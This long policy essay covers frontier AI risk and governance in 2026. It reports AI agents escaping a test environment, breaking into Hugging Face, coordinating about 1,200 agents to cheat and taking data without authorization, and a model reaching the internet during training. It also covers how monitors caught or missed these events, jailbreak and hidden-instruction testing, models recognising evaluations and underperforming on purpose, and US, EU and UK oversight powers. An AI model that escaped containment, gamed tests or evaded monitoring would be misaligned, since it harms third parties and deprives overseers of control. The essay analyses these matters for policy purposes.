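Attacks by AI agents are also harder to attribute. An agent breaks into a network much as a human hacker does, so the victim can't easily tell whether a government sent it, a criminal rented it or nobody ordered the attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, the choice between preparing for war and asking China for help depended on who was responsible. Even a victim that knows this may have only bad options. Police can arrest a hacker, but stopping an AI system running on thousands of computers in many countries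 might mean disconnecting networks that hospitals and banks need.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the entire attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The agents had left the test environment, reached the internet and taken the test's answers from Hugging Face's database.

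Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal data sets and several of its credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and data sets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI later found that they had also used four accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained access to a computer cluster and exposed some of the company's data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Their unauthorized activity went on for two months before anyone understood it.

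OpenAI found no malicious intent in the incident, and Fortune (2026) reports that the models may not even have treated what they did as cheating. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the prototype, so there was no lasting loss of control. OpenAI had also reduced the models' refusals and left some safeguards off for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about the models that customers use. But a model that breaks into a system to score well on a test can take the same data as a criminal who wants money.

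The degree of cooperation was more surprising. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, according to which around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They divided up the work, and some accepted failure at their own task to help the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her impression that this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". However, Hugging Face's staff were able to stop the agents once they noticed them, and a real takeover would have to withstand attempts to stop it.

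The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. They did not notice it lying but were not confident they would have. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. A government investigating a larger incident in a hurry would face the same problem.

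METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending got into an Australian government health portal and opened private files. Australian authorities said the agent saw no individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered the access on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, 12 weeks after the intrusion. If Australian officials had noticed it before then, they might well have suspected a foreign spy.

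### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, although it should have had none. It used an outside chatbot to try to identify who wrote a blog post. The known harm was slight, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI paused because the incident had undermined its safety case for the training. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as explaining that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect this incident, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, and OpenAI then found earlier cases that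 its monitoring had rated too low in severity.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's earlier two-week pause, in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause. However, Anthropic has reported smaller incidents with its own agents, so the two companies probably differ only in degree.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, so that staff can find weaknesses first. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* adds that any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. A central system can halt a job's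 output within 35 seconds, and if that system fails, the models' requests are blocked until it is working again.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision, so faster machinery will help only if the decision also comes faster.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though a replay is an easier test than a new incident because the monitoring's developers already knew what had happened.

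### AI that does AI research

These incidents would become more dangerous if models improved faster than the methods for controlling them. That could happen if AI took over AI research. Researchers improve a model by choosing an experiment, coding and running it, and interpreting the results. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides these skills into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying.

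A model that does part of this work speeds up development of the next model, which can do more of the work and speed up development further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it also underlies the argument that a lead in AI would keep growing. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. IFP adds that people would also oversee less of the work. A model with a tendency like the one in July might then train the next model with little human oversight.

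METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for signs of this and published its findings on November 5, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

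All these figures are uncertain. The index behind them covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

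The result bears on a threshold in Anthropic's own rules, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it had not reached that point. METR concluded that the public version of that assessment "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's estimate puts Anthropic roughly at the threshold, but its range includes values above and below it.

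The acceleration may not continue. IFP notes that even fully automated research might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Growth could also slow if companies run short of data, or if skills learned on tasks with checkable answers don't carry over to messier work. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months but was not confident in that conclusion. IFP thinks a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

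### Why experts read the same data differently

CSET held a workshop on automated AI research and described the results in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). The experts disagreed about how far automation would go and how much it would speed up progress. They also started from different assumptions about how research works, so new data could fit several of their views.

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Suppose the model does make coding 12 times as fast, but coding is only half of the research work. If the other half takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8. Thomas Kwa of METR and readers of his post on the forum LessWrong discuss this limit, which applies whenever faster coding has to wait for something else.

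People who agree that AI now speeds up the work by a factor of about two can still disagree about future progress, because they have different expectations for the tasks AI has not yet taken over. Those who think the remaining half of the work depends on human judgment will expect the speedup to stay near two, while those who expect models to learn that judgment will expect it to grow much larger. If the same twelvefold speedup extended to 90 percent of the work, the overall factor would be 1/(0.1 + 0.9/12) ≈ 5.7.

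The choice of models also matters. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. He concludes that full self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues and the remaining human work does not slow it down.

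Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and success is harder to define.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is more direct evidence about research taste than a benchmark score. But an agent that can't write a good paper alone may still save a good researcher months of work, and METR found that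 Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants.

### Plans, containment and resilience

In testimony, RAND's Mitre recommended preparing plans for a loss of control without waiting for experts to agree on how likely one is. Such a plan might specify who can order a data center to shut down, which networks the country could do without for a day, and whom to call in Beijing. Writing it would take few resources, and even an official who thinks a takeover is absurd would find it useful after an intrusion like the one in July. RAND's approach is less helpful for preventing such an incident.

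The developers try to do that with safety cases and containment. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure that a model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developer intends. Once employees and customers use the model, it needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits built into its products. The company therefore depends most on alignment when a failure could affect the most people. Its controls cover only its own systems, and anyone can run an open-weight model without them.

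Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but they expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), had argued that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions that set the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

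Their argument about pace is convincing for medicine and much of the economy, but weaker for loss of control. Hospitals must choose to adopt a new tool, but OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without the company adopting anything. The case for resilience is stronger here because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves or whether a developer's containment works. Hugging Face detected the agents and began containing them before OpenAI's team made contact, and it used open-source AI models of its own to reconstruct what the agents had done.

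## What powers should governments have over frontier models?

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training in September 2026 and when to resume. Governments increasingly want a say in such decisions. In June the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use. It relied on export law, because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

### The June executive order

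President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Since the test measures only hacking, a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus would not be covered.

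All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawfare reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from former White House adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

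The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to that model or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

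The letter followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable was unusually dangerous.

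On June 26 Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so another developer can't tell what it would have to do in the same position.

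The legal basis was new and uncertain. Commerce cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both concern exports, so a court would have to decide whether someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export.

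Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable's users never see its weights or code. The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. However, the rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

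Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked it. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The controls on Fable ended about a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

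According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce did not have other agencies review the decision, and a senior official told Congress that no such review was required.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House Accord

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

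On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then repeats the check, and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings.

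According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have until December 31 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They must have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and they aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then.

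The accord addresses the kind of failure that led OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, while the June order hardly covers such failures. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

### Is this a licensing system?

A license is permission required before doing something. The executive order does not require one, so the argument is about what would happen to a company that went ahead without permission.

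Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he explains that the government sets the standard for new models, decides who gets them early and, in practice, decides when the public may use them. After June 12 every developer knew what might happen if it refused, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by the end of June.

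Conner worries most about officials using their discretion in secret. He warns that they could give one political party early access to a model before an election and exclude the other, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He does not claim that either has happened. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

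The opposing case starts from the order's text. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need the backing of an existing or new law, and that the courts would immediately block one without it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, sees the order as standardizing what developers already did through programs such as OpenAI's trusted access. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order as rejecting an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. But it notes that a government test for dangerous models is what a mandatory system would need.

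Developers limited some releases before anyone asked them to, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. But Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, so the request to limit that release changed what happened. The courts were also slower than Just Security expected, since Fable was unavailable for 19 days and came back through negotiation.

Conner is therefore right about the effect, although "licensing" may be too generous a term, because a license holder at least has assurance that it may proceed. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch and still lost the model three days later.

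### How the government tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, did most government testing before the June order gave the central role to the NSA. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic has a similar agreement.

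In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Its staff ran them and several American models through the same 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, covering subjects such as software engineering and hacking. They also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In another test, the staff hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read, to see whether the agent would abandon its task and follow them.

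Such tests can find weaknesses but can't prove that there are none. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, but Amazon's researchers reportedly got around them in one narrow case.

Because the NSA's test is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the threshold. For decades, the government published the key lengths that brought encryption products under export controls, while keeping its methods of assessment secret.

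### Proposals compared by the power they create

CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025) compares proposals from companies, nonprofits and governments by identifying the assumptions each depends on. It does not favor any particular government power, but its method also works for the plans that appeared in 2026.

Anthropic published its *Policy on the AI Exponential* two days before receiving the Commerce Department's letter. OpenAI offered a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) has analyzed. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in November Dario Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. RAND has described four ways to make developers secure their models.

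| Power | Who proposes it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how companies develop and protect models | Amodei, Anthropic; some of RAND's options | Officials can understand what they see |
| Testing before release | Amodei, Anthropic, OpenAI | Tests find the dangerous abilities |
| Blocking a release | Anthropic, Center for American Progress | Somebody can correct a bad decision quickly |
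| Blocking training | Amodei | The danger is visible before the model is finished |
| Receiving incident reports | Members of Congress, the European Union | Developers notice incidents, and the law covers them |
| Delaying the next generation | Amodei; the employees want tools that would allow it | Rivals also wait, or the lead is long enough |

Anthropic wants developers to describe their security measures publicly and give an agency the details on request. Amodei would go further by putting evaluators inside the companies. Officials could then read material such as the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published findings.

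RAND's four options differ mainly in who enforces the security standards. The government could set binding standards for high-risk developers, or it could authorize only secure developers to sell to federal agencies. An industry group could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves with intelligence and technical help from the government. If only federal sales required authorization, a company could ignore the standards and sell elsewhere, but the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic shows that the government still has a lot of leverage as a buyer.

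**Testing and blocking releases.** Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, Quartz (2026) reports. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk involving biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control or AI that speeds up AI development.

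OpenAI proposes strengthening the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. OpenAI also wants to turn the main state laws, such as California's, into a federal law that overrides the states. Its main proposals do not include a power to block releases, so a bad test result would have an effect only if the developer, its customers or officials chose to act on it.

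The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. LawAI, a legal research group, sees legislation as the remedy for improvised controls that give companies no due process. The Atlantic Council points out that the next president can undo an executive measure as easily as the current one made it.

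**Blocking training.** One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI research prototype. A government that could only block releases could not have stopped it. But it's harder to decide when to stop training, because an unfinished model can't be fully tested. Amodei's evaluators would have to find evidence of danger earlier, so this power would be nearly useless without the first power.

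An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June, and the company told Australia 12 weeks later. About a month of that delay came after OpenAI discovered the incident. A duty to report such incidents would shorten that month, but not the time OpenAI took to discover what had happened. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act applies at a later step, requiring the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders once it receives a report of a serious incident.

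**Delay.** Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and research could continue with older models during the wait. METR estimates that Anthropic progresses about twice as fast as before with AI's help and 1.2 times as fast without it. By a rough calculation, 90 days with no AI at all would therefore produce 90 × 1.2 = 108 days of progress at the earlier rate. With AI's help, the same progress would take 54 days, so the wait would set the company back by at most 36 days.

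By that estimate, the United States could make about five such waits before using up a lead of six and a half months, even if China never waited. But each wait would use up more of the lead as AI did more of the research. If progress were ten times as fast as before, the same wait would reduce the lead by up to 79 days. Waiting would therefore reduce the lead most when there was most reason to check a model before letting it build another.

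The employees' letter asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international effort addresses the weakest assumption behind a delay, that other countries will also wait. It might also appeal to officials who, as Qian found, never think the American lead is large enough to allow a delay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

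Regulatory capture means that an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force because audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so strict rules could protect leading companies from new competitors. A developer of open-weight models would also struggle to comply with any rule that assumes it can withdraw a model.

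Anthropic's thresholds partly answer Sacks's objection that the rules could benefit large AI companies, because they would exempt companies with little revenue and modest research budgets. In September, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but their support does little to rebut Sacks, since all three run large AI companies that might benefit from the same rules.

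Anthropic's conduct in June is better evidence of its motives. In its statement protesting the loss of its two best models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A company that wanted rules only to burden its rivals would probably have chosen another moment to call for them. The proposed delay would also be hardest on whichever company had the strongest model.

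### Europe, Britain and dependence on American models

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian break-in. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty depends on how regulators read the definition of a serious incident, which mostly covers actual harm. A security agency would want to know about an agent that escaped and was caught before it did damage, but the law may not require the developer to report it.

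Britain relies on expertise more than legal power. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and publishes many of the results, but it is not a regulator and can't block a release. Its influence depends on continued access to models. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the Commerce Department's letter made no exception for allies, so its wording also barred British government testers.

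The European Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but neither it nor the British government can make an American company supply one. On June 12, a hospital in Manchester or a bank in Toronto could have lost a tool it used every day because of a letter that neither its government nor the public had seen. When Commerce began to relax the order, the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics. Conner notes that the unpublished framework also leaves open whether developers may share models with other governments.

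A country worried about being cut off from American models can run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it accepts one that is some months behind the frontier and probably Chinese. A US ally defending its power grid might reasonably want an American model for daily work and an open-weight backup that its engineers have already tested.

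## How far can these assessments be trusted?

A reader can doubt an assessment of frontier AI for two separate reasons. Its author may have had a reason to slant it, or the evidence may be too weak to support it. A warning may be right even if the company issuing it profits from it, and a careful researcher with nothing to gain may still have weak evidence because the model they tested was outdated.

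### What developers gain and lose by warning

A developer's warning about its model also advertises the model. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release, banks learned which model they would want for checking their own software. Warnings can also attract staff who care about safety, and they can build support for rules that would burden smaller rivals, which critics call regulatory capture.

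Developers' warnings can hurt their own business. Anthropic lost its two best models for weeks in June after telling the public how capable such systems were, and OpenAI interrupted some of its training because of Astra's hacking ability.

A developer's commercial incentive to make its models safe depends partly on who buys them. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that governments and businesses tend to avoid risk, so selling to them creates this incentive. It is weaker with consumers, because they know less about what they are buying and misuse may harm other people instead. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no outside customer for it, so CNAS wants companies to report some severe risks from internal use to the government.

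### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that the company's filing for investors included 93 pages on risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Anthropic thus presented AI that does AI research as a potential advantage over competitors, though it also warns that such AI could escape human control.

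Readers can learn little about Anthropic's sincerity from the 93 pages. US securities law requires companies to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include everything.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

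A coalition this broad is harder to dismiss as a faction, but its members may have signed for incompatible reasons. Safety researchers presumably object to the racing, and accelerationists to the lobbying for regulation. Some signatories also have businesses to protect. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement singles out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to win investors and political influence. It says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and does not try to show that Anthropic is less safe than they are.

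Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026). But in October Amodei had answered similar complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the dropped commitment to pause, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the deals and the spending ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the draft bill.

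His main defense was that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up money for safety. His examples included strict biology filters, the delayed release of Mythos, the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and the fight with the Pentagon.

These sacrifices are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that they "aren't faking it". But a company can believe its warnings and still race its competitors. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried and thinks this makes the company hypocritical. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said that both companies cared more about beating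 competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026).

On the day of the share sale, Amodei compared AI's acceleration to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and put the rest of its effort into safety. Taken literally, which he probably didn't intend, that is 1.5 times the old speed. METR estimates Anthropic's actual pace at 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Because that range includes 1.5, even the best outside measurement can't show whether Anthropic is keeping to such a limit.

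### Who pays RAND and CSET

Government contracts have long supplied most of RAND's income, and a British government body commissioned its trial of AI-assisted hacking. RAND's AI center relies more on donors. *Managing Risks, Preserving Progress* (2026), a webinar on Steph Guerra's plan for biosecurity, was funded by RAND's own investment fund and several donors. One was the National Philanthropic Trust, which gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. RAND says its clients and donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

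Coefficient Giving's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who now gives money to CSET.

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists that year's donors by the size of their gifts:

| Gift | Some of the donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls; Google.org, Google's charitable arm |
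| $100,000 to $999,999 | Eric Schmidt; the Hewlett and Smith Richardson foundations |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple; Leidos, a defense contractor |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Nvidia |

Coefficient Giving is not on the list, though as Open Philanthropy it provided the $55 million that launched CSET in 2019.

Funding probably influences researchers' choice of questions more than their findings. A donor who fears engineered pandemics will pay for studies of them, and RAND's disclaimer covers only findings, not the choice of subject. The findings don't always suit the donors. RAND's first test of AI-assisted attack planning found that the models gave no significant help, which did not support the case for alarm. CSET says its work on Chinese military contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, exports that Nvidia would like to expand.

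### Personal ties

Jason Matheny founded CSET and became RAND's president in 2022. Until December 2023 he was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET, and sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Ben Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, used to work at CSET. RAND also runs a project called Canary with METR, whose tests of developers' models serve as outside evidence.

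Politico criticized this network in two articles in 2023. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the fellows would shift attention from present harms to rules that favored leading companies. In December it reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed. Matheny left the Anthropic trust that month, and Anthropic said he did so to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

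Ties to a developer don't always produce favorable treatment. In October 2023, while Toner was on OpenAI's board, she co-wrote a CSET paper that compared the rushed launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early Claude. Sam Altman complained to her about it. A suspicious reader could reply that the paper praised Anthropic, in which the backer of CSET's main funder had invested.

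Much of the overlap arose innocently, because few people understood both AI and security policy in 2019. But people who have worked together for years may share assumptions that no disclosure form would reveal, such as how soon AGI will arrive. Agreement among RAND, CSET and Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups.

### What the tests can't establish

Even an honest assessment can quickly become outdated. RAND's finding that chatbots gave hackers little help was out of date within four weeks of publication, and newer models had overtaken those tested in Active Site's biology trial before the results appeared.

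Negative findings go out of date faster than positive ones. If a model has taken over a simulated network in a test, later models will almost certainly be able to do it too. A finding that no model can do this applies only to the models tested, with the tools and computing time they had. Officials should therefore date any assurance they base on such a finding.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Anthropic ran automated tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on this in about 13 percent of the transcripts. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with a customer. This mainly weakens tests of whether a model will misbehave. Tests of ability are more robust because a model can't fake a working exploit, although it can hide a skill by failing on purpose.

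Secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing the NSA's test for covered models, the evidence against Fable or the details behind Senator Warner's remark about classified systems. Officials with clearances may have good reasons for alarm that they can't share, or they may be relying on weak evidence that nobody outside has challenged.

Outside testers need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer may not invite back a tester that embarrasses it. Testers with access do sometimes criticize the developer, as METR did with Anthropic's own assessment, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

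### Who has forecast AI well?

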